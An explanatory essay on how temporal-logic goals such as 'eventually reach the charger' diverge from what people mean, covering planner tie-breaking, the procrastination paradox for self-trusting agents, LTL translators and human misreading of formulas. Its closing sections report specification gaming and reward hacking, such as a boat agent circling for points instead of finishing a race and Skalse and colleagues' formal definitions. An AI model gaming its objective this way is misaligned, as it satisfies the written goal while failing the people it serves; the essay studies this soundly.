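The planner would choose the long route however much the robot cost, because neither the formula nor the satisfaction probability includes the cost of a fall. The risk of wrecking an expensive robot could justify that route, but it doesn't explain the planner's choice.

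In some models with infinitely many possible situations, a longer delay can always give a higher probability of reaching the target. *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations* (2015) studies populations whose members multiply or die at random while a controller chooses among the rules for some of them. In one example, applying a certain rule to a member immediately gives it a 1/3 probability of leading to the target. Delaying the rule longer always raises this probability, which approaches 1/2, but never applying the rule gives probability 0, so no strategy is best. The house has finitely many states, so it has a best policy, however slow that policy may be.

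### Breaking ties for a vehicle with a battery

Blahoudek and co-authors encountered the tie-breaking problem in planning for vehicles that can run out of power. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduced their model, the consumption MDP. Each action uses some amount of a resource, such as charge, the agent can store a limited amount of it, and certain states refill the store at once. In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (2021), Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues look for a policy that reaches the target with probability 1 without ever running out of the resource. They acknowledge that their method "does not consider the number of steps at all".

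At each state, the planner chooses an action based on how much charge the agent needs to use it safely. In the paper's small example, two actions both need 2 units. The first reaches the target in 2 steps for certain. The second leads toward the target with probability 1/10 and otherwise sends the agent back through a refill, so it needs an average of 10 attempts of 2 steps each, or 20 steps. Both policies succeed with probability 1, and since the two actions need the same charge, the basic algorithm chooses between them at random.

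Their "goal-leaning" rule changes only the tie-break. The planner evaluates each action for a particular next state, the one from which the agent is to make progress. Among actions that need equally little charge, the new rule picks the one most likely to lead to that state. In the example, the quick action has probability 1 of leading there and the other has 1/10, so the rule picks the quick action. The proof of correctness carries over unchanged because it doesn't depend on how the planner breaks ties.

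The rule has no effect when there is no tie. If the slow action needs only 1 unit of charge, the planner chooses it even when the agent has plenty. Blahoudek and colleagues therefore added a user-set threshold, and the planner ignores hoped-for outcomes with a lower probability when it compares actions. A second pass without the threshold covers the cases where the agent must rely on an unlikely outcome. In the modified example, an agent with 2 units then takes the quick action and arrives in 2 steps, while an agent with 1 unit tries the slow action first and needs 3.8 steps on average.

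They tested both ideas in a simulation of an underwater vehicle on a grid of 20 × 20 cells, with one refill point and one target. Weak moves use little energy, but the current may carry the vehicle off course. Strong moves always succeed and use much more. The researchers ran each policy 10,000 times:

| How the planner chose actions | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Random tie-break | More than 200 |
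| Goal-leaning | 51.27 |
| Goal-leaning, threshold 0.3 | 19.53 |
| Goal-leaning, threshold 0.5 | 15.00 |

All four policies reach the target with probability 1, yet under the random tie-break none of the 10,000 runs arrived within the first 200 steps. Changing how the planner broke ties made the vehicle at least 3.9 times as fast on average. The fastest policy used more energy, because almost all its moves were strong ones.

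These figures come from one simulated environment, and Blahoudek and colleagues warn that the best threshold depends on the model. They also construct a case in which both rules choose an action that takes 2⅔ steps on average, although another action takes 2. Choosing the fastest policy would require computing expected arrival times, and they knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for doing this in consumption MDPs.

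## Could an agent put the goal off for ever?

A planner that computes one route and follows it to the end brings the robot to the charger, however slowly. An agent that plans afresh at every step may never get there. Put the robot in the living room of the two-route house, with the gate across the stairs, and let arrival be worth 1 whenever it happens and 0 if it never happens. At step 0 the robot compares two plans. "Go now" gets it to the charger at step 10 and is worth 1. "Wait one step, then go" gets it there at step 11 and is also worth 1. Waiting is no worse, so the robot waits. At step 1 it is in the same room with the same two plans, and it waits again. If it breaks every tie this way, its trace is

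{living room}, {living room}, {living room}, …

This trace violates F charger ("eventually reach the charger"), although every plan the robot made satisfied it. The robot carried out only the first step of each plan, and the trace made up of those first steps is not one of the plans.

The robot's mistake is to overvalue waiting. At step 0 it can choose to wait, but it can't commit to what it will do at step 1, because it will reconsider then. The plan "wait one step, then go" is worth 1 only if the robot does go. If the robot correctly predicted that it would always wait, it would value waiting at 0 and going at 1, so it would go at once.

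Accurate self-prediction does not quite solve this problem. Suppose the robot always predicts its later choices correctly, waits if it would leave at some later step, and leaves otherwise. No pattern of choices fits this rule. If the robot would leave at step n, it would not leave at any later step. But then it would have no later departure to wait for at step n + 1, so the rule would make it leave there too. If it would never leave, the rule makes it leave immediately. Stephen Yablo's 1993 paradox has the same form. In it, each person in an endless queue thinks that everyone further back is thinking something untrue. An agent with this rule must be wrong about its later choices at some step, and the robot that waits for ever is wrong at every step.

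### A button and a line of successors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied an agent that can prove its mistaken prediction. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents the central theorem, by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the plainest version of the example. An agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same situation one step later, with the same program.

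The agent seems to be built cautiously. Its default action is to press, and it does something else only if it has a formal proof that the alternative is at least as good. Here is the proof it finds for waiting:

1. If I wait, my successor (the agent at the next step) will either press the button or wait.
2. If my successor presses it, the goal is met.
3. If my successor waits, it will have proved that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and so that the goal will still be met.
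4. Whatever my successor proves is true.
5. Either way the goal will be met, so waiting is as good as pressing.

The agent can check the first three lines by reading its own program, but it has to take line 4 on trust. It accepts the proof and waits, each successor finds the same proof and waits too, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares set the value of waiting equal to the value of whatever the successor does. If every successor waits, the equation only sets a number equal to itself, so 1 satisfies it as well as 0.

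### Why line 4 looks safe

The agent relies on its proof system because it takes the system's theorems to be true. Its successor uses the same system, so it seems arbitrary for the agent to trust its own proofs and doubt the successor's. An agent that improves itself also has a practical need for this trust, which is the subject of Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper, an agent cannot predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart. It has to approve the successor on general grounds, such as "it acts only on proofs, and its proofs are reliable". Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but they know of no better formal model of this abstract reasoning. They present the button as an example of what can happen when a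 system trusts its own reasoning too much.

Mathematical logic strictly limits that trust. For the statement 0 = 1, line 4 becomes "if the system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to a claim that the system never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove that claim about itself. Löb's theorem is more general. If a system proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it also proves the statement itself. An agent that adopts line 4 for every statement can therefore prove anything, including that pressing the button is its worst option.

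An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot use line 4, so it finds no proof in favour of waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares say that ZFC solves the paradox this way. But the same limitation prevents the agent from justifying even obviously safe changes to its own program.

One way round Gödel's result is to give each agent a different system. T₀ proves that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ proves the same about T₂, and so on without end, so no system has to prove this about itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built a chain like this that contains no contradiction. But suppose agent n presses the button unless it can prove in Tₙ that a later agent will. Agent n + 1 will either press or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that someone after it will. Since Tₙ proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, agent n can prove that a later agent will press the button, so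 it waits. Every other agent waits for the same reason, so no one presses the button, even though every system proves that someone will.

A system can be free of contradiction and still be wrong about whether the button is ever pressed because, according to Yudkowsky's note, systems in such a chain have only nonstandard models. These are number systems that contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra elements larger than all of them. In such a model, an agent presses the button at a "step" that comes after every ordinary step. F p requires an ordinary step number, so a run in which the agents wait at all of those steps violates "eventually pressed".

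Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, built an endless chain of systems that prove only true statements. Each system trusts the next only about statements of the form "at every step, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each step. If the next system proved a false statement of this kind, it could also check the step where the statement fails, and would contradict itself. Trusting the next system to be consistent is therefore enough. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is the safety property "do not destroy the world". Pressing the button is not a suitable goal, because no single step can refute "someone will press it eventually", and extending the same trust to an "eventually" goal brings the paradox back.

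The problem can also arise without formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares note that a system designed by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has almost the same problem. The informal argument assumes only that the agent has enough trust in its successor's reasoning.

### The wine that keeps improving

The robot and the button agent choose between equally good options, but in a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983, waiting is better. A drinker who will never die owns a bottle of "EverBetter" wine, which improves every day. Let its value on day t be 1 − (1/2)ᵗ⁺¹, which gives 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. There is therefore no best day to open the bottle, and a drinker who always waits for a better day never tastes the wine.

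*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) cites the wine puzzle alongside a harsher, original one. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As each day in Hell ends, he gets the same offer again, with the new days in Heaven added to those he is already owed. If he stopped after n deals, he would spend n more days in Heaven than in Hell, but he accepts every deal and so spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that his mistake is judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The robot in the living room does consider its later choices, but predicts them wrongly.

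### The jump at infinity

In all three cases, the value of never acting differs from the limit of the values of acting later and later.

| | Act at step 0 | Act at step 1 | Act at step 2 | Limit for ever longer delays | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger or button | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving Hell (days ahead) | 0 | 1 | 2 | None: grows without bound | Hell for ever |

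A trace that first reaches the charger at step j matches the trace of endless waiting at every step before j. As j grows, the two match for longer, so endless waiting is the limit of these traces. The jump occurs because every one of these traces satisfies F charger but their limit does not. A safety property such as "never go onto the stairs" has no such jump, because if the limit trace had a step on the stairs, every trace that matched it beyond that step would have it too.

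An agent that compares "now" with "one step later" compares only finite delays, so it never considers the value in the last column, even though that is the value it gets.

### Committing to a plan

Suppose the robot can bind itself at step 0 to leave at step 5. It then reaches the charger, and no other plan would have been better, since every departure time is worth 1. A much weaker commitment is also enough. If the robot switches plans only when it finds a strictly better one, it will never switch.

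The weaker rule doesn't help the drinker, because waiting another day is always strictly better. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point with the Satan's apple puzzle, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants as much apple as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. She may plan to stop after a million, but one more piece would still do no harm, so if she can revise her plan, she has a good reason to do so each time. A binding plan would keep her in the Garden, but it wouldn't settle when to stop, because for any number she picks, a larger one is better.

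The binding also has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve has an independent chance of 0.0000001 of taking each later piece, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. Such lapses would help the button agent. If it always intends to wait but has the same independent chance of pressing by accident at each step, it will eventually press with probability 1, after 10 million steps on average.

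Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that can't bind itself to a plan is irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. In LTL his goal is GF one, which has the same form as "keep going back to the charger". No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he always says "0". They hold that if he could have formed an intention to say "1", it was irrational not to, but if he could not, none of his decisions was irrational. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) rejects the broader defence that ruin doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves. A robot's designer does not have to settle this dispute, because the designer decides whether the robot may abandon its plan.

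### Acting now when nothing is better

A tie-break in favour of acting now is simpler. With it, the robot leaves at step 0, the button agent presses at once, and Fred says "1" every time and wins. The lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) describe an economic model of procrastination that includes this rule, so a person who is indifferent between doing a task now and later does it now. For the robot, "acting" has to mean making progress towards the charger, since it could also keep moving by circling the living room.

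This removes the postponement only where choices are tied, and none are in the wine example. It also doesn't repair the first chain of proof systems, which still prove that an imaginary line of postponing agents would press the button, whatever the real agents do.

Demanding proof that an alternative is strictly better can also block useful changes. A Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't rule out a contradiction in its own proof system. If there were one, carrying on could lead to the best possible policy, so the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

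### Adding a last step

With a deadline, the robot can reason backwards. If it has to be at the charger by step 100 and needs 10 moves, it must leave by step 90. At every step before that, waiting is as good as going, so a robot that waits whenever it can will leave at step 90. The deadline stops it from putting the goal off for ever, but it still uses all the time it has.

A sequence of proof systems can also limit how long an agent waits. Fallenstein and Soares describe one in which T₇ proves that T₆ can be trusted, T₆ proves the same of T₅, and so on down to T₀, which is plain ZFC. An agent that starts with T₇ can put off pressing the button seven times. The agent left with T₀ has no proof that justifies waiting, so it presses the button.

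With a deadline, the drinker opens the wine on the last permitted day. But a deadline one day later would have given a better wine, so whoever sets the deadline faces the same problem the drinker had without one.

### Making delay cost something

Discounting multiplies the value of success by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, leaving now is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, and leaving one step later is worth about 0.314, so leaving now is strictly better. As the delay grows, the value of arriving also falls towards 0, the value of never arriving, so there is no longer a jump between the two.

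Discounting also helps the agents that rely on proofs. It limits how much value events after step T can add, and this limit shrinks to 0 as T grows. Fallenstein and Soares use this to rewrite "this action is at least as good as the default" as a statement about every finite T. Fallenstein's sound chain can handle statements of that form, provided a computer can calculate the values and discount factors.

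Discounting also gives the drinker a best day to open the wine. With γ = 0.9, the wine is worth 0.5 on day 0, 0.675 on day 1, about 0.709 on day 2 and about 0.683 on day 3, so the drinker should open it on day 2. But whether there is a best day depends on how fast the wine improves. If its value doubled every day, its discounted value would still grow by 80% a day, and the drinker would again have a reason to wait for ever.

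## What do people mean by "return to the charger", and what gets written down?

People who tell a robot to return to the charger take for granted that it will leave now, go directly, arrive before its battery dies, break nothing on the way, and stay at the charger. The formula F charger ("eventually reach the charger") includes none of these expectations. Some of them are hard to express in LTL, and the usual ways of translating English into formulas omit most of the others.

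### Five unspoken assumptions

A writer can add several of the assumptions to the formula, provided the model has the right basic propositions:

| Assumption | Formula | What the formula still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Stay there | FG charger | Arriving after any delay |
| Arrive before the battery dies | ¬empty U charger | Roaming until the battery is nearly empty |
| Break nothing | G ¬damage | Never moving at all |
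| Leave now | X ¬living_room | Turning back one step later |
| Go directly | None that works in every house | |

FG charger means that the robot is always at the charger from some step onwards. G ¬damage means that the robot never causes damage, but this depends on the modeller having marked which moves cause it. Few speakers would think to mention the vase or the laptop cable before something happened to it.

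Directness is harder to write down because it depends on the map as well as the trace. In the two-route house, the 40-move trip through the kitchen is a detour if the way past the staircase is clear. If a sofa blocks that way, the same trip is as direct as possible. The trace is identical in both cases, so any LTL formula has the same truth value in both. A limit on the number of moves would work for one house, but the right limit depends on where the furniture is.

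Suppose the owner writes the other four assumptions into one formula and the robot's battery lasts three hours. The robot leaves the living room on its first move, drives around the safe rooms for two hours and fifty minutes, and docks with ten minutes of charge left. It breaks nothing and never leaves the charger again. It has satisfied all four assumptions, but most owners would still think something was wrong with it.

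### Evidence that people expect efficient action

People begin to expect directness early in life. In 1995, the psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed 12-month-old infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer at the old jump, which now cleared nothing, than at a new, straight path. Psychologists usually interpret longer looking as surprise. A second group, who had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way, showed no such difference.

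That experiment used shapes on a screen, and looking time is an indirect measure. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa applied a similar idea to robots in 2013. They called a robot's motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and they modelled the expected motion as the most efficient one, such as the shortest path. An owner who has just said "return to the charger" knows the goal, so under this model the owner expects the robot to take a short route.

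Dragan and her co-authors also described a reason to take a longer path. They called motion legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly work it out from the motion. A robot hand reaching for one of two objects can make its choice clearer by swinging wide of the other, although that path is less efficient. A visitor who meets the robot in the hall and did not hear the instruction might likewise prefer a path that shows early where the robot is going.

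Sometimes the speaker has a particular route in mind. If a baby is asleep beside the staircase, the owner may want the robot to go through the kitchen, and may not say so because the robot always goes that way. "Return" can also mean "go back the way you came". In that case, a robot that came through the kitchen should not take the 10-move trip past the staircase, even if it is faster. So "as fast as possible" is a good guess at what the formula omits, but the speaker may have meant a specific route instead.

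### How "visit" becomes "eventually"

Few people write formulas from scratch. Most use specification patterns, which pair a recurring requirement with a fill-in-the-blank formula. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a widely used collection for software in 1999, and *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* did the same for robots with 22 patterns. Schön and colleagues combined parts of both in a shared library, where "visit" has the formula F p and corresponds to "existence" in the software collection.

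The library does distinguish a visit from a stay, with a separate "reach and stay" pattern, FG p. It has less to offer on speed. Its reaction pattern comes in two versions, one in which the response comes eventually and one in which it holds at the same step as the trigger. For a robot with a low battery, these would be

G(low_battery ⇒ F charger)
G(low_battery ⇒ charger).

The first sets no limit on how long the robot can take. The second requires the robot to be at the charger the moment its battery runs low, which is impossible if the robot is in the living room. The owner wants something between the two.

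Translators that learn from examples inherit these choices. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that finds the phrases for places in a command, matches them to a map, and translates the rest into LTL. The translation step was trained and tested on formulas from 15 of the robotic patterns. One of the tests is for robustness to paraphrasing. A system that has learned to translate "Go to chase" (a bank) as F chase should produce the same formula for "Visit chase".

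Treating the two commands as equivalent makes sense if the only question is whether the robot gets to the bank. But "visit" suggests that it will leave again, while "go to" suggests that it will wait there, and F chase allows either. Translating "hurry to the bank" as F chase would lose the verb's main point, because the formula cannot express a request for speed.

### A translator that answers questions

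Schön and colleagues' translator uses a classifier, which reads the instruction and chooses among fixed answers to a list of questions, rather than generating a formula word by word. Four questions are enough for the earlier example of visiting street 5 and avoiding parking lot 2: whether the instruction contains a visit, which place to visit, whether it contains something to avoid, and which place to avoid. The network produces all the answers in a single pass, and a separate program inserts them into the patterns' formulas. For deeply nested formulas, a second version builds the formula from the outside in, choosing a symbol for each open position.

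They compared it with language models small enough to run on a laptop, which they trained on the same data, and with two large cloud models. They used three benchmarks. Open APs has robot instructions that mention places and objects the translator does not know in advance. Unseen Patterns has formula shapes absent from the training data. Mine Rover has commands for a vehicle inspecting an underground mine.

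| Benchmark | Test pairs | Question-based translator | Best small language model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open APs | 678 | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Unseen Patterns | 1,992 | 66.3% | 52.2% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Mine Rover | 599 | 95.4% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

On the Mine Rover commands, the small translator performs nearly as well as the cloud models, although each cloud model had only one run. It also needs far less computing power, and takes about a second per command on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

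Accuracy here means logical equivalence to a reference formula supplied with the test. For the instruction "visit street 5", the reference is F street_5, so a translation that added a two-minute deadline would be marked wrong, even if the speaker wanted one. A perfect score on "visit" therefore does not show how soon the robot will arrive.

Schön and colleagues' own analysis makes it possible to put a number on this. Let E be the event that the translator is able to output a formula equivalent to the one the user intends. Then

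accuracy = P(E) × P(correct translation given E) ≤ P(E).

On Open APs they estimate P(E) at 99.4%, because their question list can produce an equivalent of 674 of the 678 reference formulas. That estimate assumes the reference formula is what the user meant. Suppose instead that half the people who say "visit" mean "within a few minutes" without saying it, and that no formula on the list includes that time limit. Then P(E) for those commands is at most 50%, so the translator captures what people meant at most half the time, even if it matches every reference formula.

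Nobody can check such a figure on the Mine Rover test, because no person gave its commands. A program generated them from formulas, and a language model reworded them. Schön and colleagues say that human-written instructions are scarce and plan to collect more.

### One sentence, two kinds of time

The mine rover can obey a deadline when a command states one. Its propositions include clocks for 30, 60 and 120 seconds. One of the example commands tells it to pick up an explosive charge, use it on vein 2, leave the blast zone within 60 seconds, and "then return to the exit". With "site" for the place to be blasted, the template for blasting and then leaving is

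F(explosive ∧ site ∧ F exit) ∧ G(explosive ⇒ (¬deadline_60 U ¬blast_zone)).

After the rover places the explosive, it must leave the blast zone before the 60-second clock runs out. "Return to the exit" is written as F exit ("eventually at the exit"), so once the rover is clear of the blast, it can take a week to return and still satisfy the formula. The person giving the command stated a time limit where a mistake would destroy the rover, and presumably thought it was obvious that the rover should also return promptly.

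The same thing happens in the rover's safety rules. "If a person is nearby, hold still" becomes G(person ⇒ hold), which applies at the same step. "If you detect gas, go to the exit and report" becomes G(gas ⇒ F(exit ∧ report)), which sets no limit on how long the rover may stay in the gas, even though this is the rule where a speaker would most want some urgency. The pattern library supplies this formula without a limit because reaching the exit takes time, whereas the rover can hold still instantly.

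### Asking the user

A translator could ask the user about a missing time limit. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a translator that instead asks for help choosing the formula's next operator or proposition. It builds the formula piece by piece, and at each step a language model answers several times which one comes next. A statistical method called conformal prediction uses the spread of answers to form a set that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has more than one member, a second model narrows it down, and if several options remain, the user picks one. In one comparison, adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed a user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

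This method finds points on which the models' answers vary. For "return to the charger", a model given many examples may produce "eventually" every time, and then the user is never asked. Even when the user is asked, they choose among the options the models produced, so "within two minutes" is available only if a model produced it.

Sundarsingh and colleagues count a translation as correct only if the formula is equivalent to the instruction itself, meaning that exactly the same plans satisfy both. This is stricter than requiring a match with a reference formula. So F charger correctly translates "return to the charger" only if a robot that wanders for 116 days before returning has followed the instruction. They treat "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" as equivalent to a formula with two nested "eventually" operators, so they apparently read instructions as having no time limit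 unless one is stated.

### What a missing time means to NASA's tool

Some engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English. The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, turns sentences such as "The vehicle shall always satisfy …" into logic. It offers ten timings, including "immediately", "always", "never", "eventually" and "within N time steps". If the writer leaves the timing out, FRET assumes "eventually", according to *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft* by Pressburger, Katis and colleagues. "The robot shall satisfy at_charger" therefore means F charger, whereas contract law would commonly read a missing deadline as "within a reasonable time".

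There is a case for defaulting to "eventually", since it excludes less than "immediately", "always" or "within N steps". A response that meets any of these also comes eventually. If FRET supplied a time limit, the number would not come from the requirement's author. But the default also lets an author who forgot the timing, or thought it obvious, write a complete requirement without any warning that something is missing.

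The aircraft that Pressburger and colleagues worked on shows what a requirement's author loses by leaving out a time limit. It takes off and lands on rotors and cruises on wings, and they wanted it to change from wings to rotors within 10 time steps. It started at 120 knots, could slow by at most 10 knots per step, and had to reach 20 knots before the change. Slowing down takes 10 steps and the final switch takes one more. FRET's analysis showed that no system could meet a limit of 10, but that a limit of 11 was achievable. Without a time limit, the requirement would have passed, because a transition completed in 11 steps is completed eventually, and they would not have learned that it needs at least 11.

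Their first draft had a different omission. They had written down when the aircraft must change flight modes, but not that it otherwise stays in its current mode. The analysis then found a run that satisfied every requirement and went from wings to rotors in a single step at about 120 knots. The engineers had assumed that a mode persists until something changes it, and they had to add this as a requirement for each mode.

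### How people read formulas

Someone reviewing the formula before the robot uses it might notice that it sets no limit, but several experiments on how well people read temporal logic have had discouraging results.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied misunderstandings of LTL over two years. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, and then gave the most revealing ones to three other groups. These are the shares of wrong answers when people translated in each direction:

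| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The rates are probably higher than for everyday formulas, because the questions were chosen for the mistakes they produced. Still, most of the formulas were short, and writing them was clearly harder than reading them. The most common mistake in writing them was leaving out an "always". Some students also assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula changes it, much as the aircraft engineers did with flight modes. About half of the 57 students misread "until" as its weak version, in which the awaited event need never happen.

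One mistake was to read "eventually" as picking out the first time something happens. When asked to write "the red light is on in exactly one state", several people, including researchers, wrote F(red ∧ XG ¬red), assuming that F meant the first time the light comes on, after which it must stay off. In LTL, F can pick out any step, so the formula also allows the light to come on many times before the last. Greenman and colleagues call the mistaken reading "eager". It is different from reading "eventually" as "soon", because the first time the light comes on could still be a million steps away.

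The study could hardly have detected people who read "eventually" as "soon". Every trace that participants were asked to check against a formula had four states followed by a fifth that repeated forever, so anything that happened at all happened within five steps. Testing whether people think a late arrival counts would require traces with later arrivals.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, ran an experiment closer to the owner's problem. They asked 62 people, most of them unfamiliar with formal methods, to check signal temporal logic specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a plan that loses. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage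 points. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Most of the errors were about specifications that allowed a loss. Participants misjudged these more often than not, though they were usually right about valid ones. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

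Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, when they should have considered every plan the specification allowed. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits F charger well. A reader who imagines the robot driving straight to the charger has found a good plan that satisfies the formula, and sees no reason to look for a bad one. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which trained computer scientists reasoned less strictly about specifications that referred to real things. A charger is one of these, and readers know what robots normally do with it.

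Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's checking with active learning, in which learners work with the material instead of only reading it. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. That is higher than in the earlier experiment, but active learning does not explain the rise, because accuracy did not differ significantly between people who had it, people who had it with feedback, and people who had neither.

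Siu and colleagues also proposed showing readers example runs alongside each specification. The choice of example would matter a good deal for F charger, because a 10-move run to the charger would confirm what the owner already assumes, while the 116-day tour would show what the formula leaves out.

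## How does satisfying a specification come apart from doing the task?

A robot's owner prefers a direct trip to the charger over a tour of the house that ends there, but both trips satisfy F charger ("eventually reach the charger") equally well. Such a tie is one way a specification can fail to match what a person wants. A specification can also rank two behaviours in the wrong order or omit something the person cares about.

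OpenAI trained a learning system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for the points it earned, expecting that to make it race well. The boat went round in circles hitting targets that were worth points, and never finished the race. Circling scored higher than finishing, which was the wrong ranking for what the designers wanted.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes the best-known example of an omission from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. After training, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward doesn't depend on it.

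A specification that omits something important can rank a bad outcome equal to a good one or above it. If the robot can go around the vase without losing time, its reward is the same whether or not it breaks the vase. If the detour is long enough to leave it with one fewer box, its reward is higher for breaking the vase. Each omission needs its own remedy. Telling the robot to hurry makes driving straight better than wandering, but it also gives the robot a reason to take the shorter route through the vase.

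### Ties and reversals, defined

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally distinguishes a tie from a wrong ranking. It compares two reward functions, R₁ for what the person wants and R₂ for what the designer wrote down. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average total rewards that a policy π earns under R₁ and R₂, respectively.

The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

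J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if three conditions hold:

- Whenever J₁(π) < J₁(π′), J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′).
- Whenever J₁(π) = J₁(π′), J₂(π) = J₂(π′).
- At least one pair of policies has equal J₂ but different J₁.

A simplification can therefore turn a preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference or create a new one. The simplification is trivial if J₂ is the same for every policy.

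Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a worse result never earns more than a better one, because the forgotten kitchen can at most make up for one rewarded room. If the designer rewards only the attic, the pair of reward functions is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

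Skalse and colleagues do not discuss temporal logic, but their definitions need only two ways of valuing policies, and the satisfaction probability of F charger can be one of them. Take the two-route house with the gate across the stairs, so that the robot cannot fall, and give the owner some invented values:

| Policy | Value to the owner | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the charger | 100 | 1 |
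| Tour the house for 116 days, then go to the charger | 1 | 1 |
| Never go | 0 | 0 |
| Drive straight with probability 0.9, otherwise never go | 90 | 0.9 |

The formula ties all policies that are certain to arrive, such as those in the top two rows, so among these it is a trivial simplification of the owner's ranking. Adding "never go" makes the simplification non-trivial, because the formula correctly ranks that policy last. Adding the bottom row makes the formula and the owner's ranking a hackable pair, because the owner prefers a 90% chance of a prompt arrival to the tour, while a planner that maximises satisfaction probability prefers the tour.

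With the gate open, the staircase route is a risky policy of this kind. An owner who prefers the 40-move trip through the kitchen to the staircase route agrees with the planner, but few owners would prefer the 40,000-move detour.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid with reward functions. If the set includes every policy that chooses its actions from the current state, with or without randomness, then two reward functions can be an unhackable pair only if one of them is trivial or both rank the policies in the same order. Their argument for policies with memory also mixes a good policy with a bad one. But if the set of policies is finite, as when a robot picks from a short list of approved routes, every reward function has some unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

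They concede that their definition is strict. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no learning system would ever find those policies, and hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The written reward must correlate with the true one under that policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the written reward does worse than the base policy on the true reward. By this standard, hacking can occur even when the written reward scores the two policies equally. If the base policy drives straight to the charger and the correlation holds, the 116-day tour is hacking, because it is optimal for the formula and much worse for the owner.

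### A rule that nothing triggers

A robot can also satisfy a formal specification without doing the task if the specification depends on a condition that never becomes true. An owner might write G(low_battery ⇒ F charger), which requires the robot to go to the charger at some point after its battery runs low. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the battery gauge is broken and always reads full, low_battery never becomes true, and the robot satisfies the formula even when its battery runs out in the hall.

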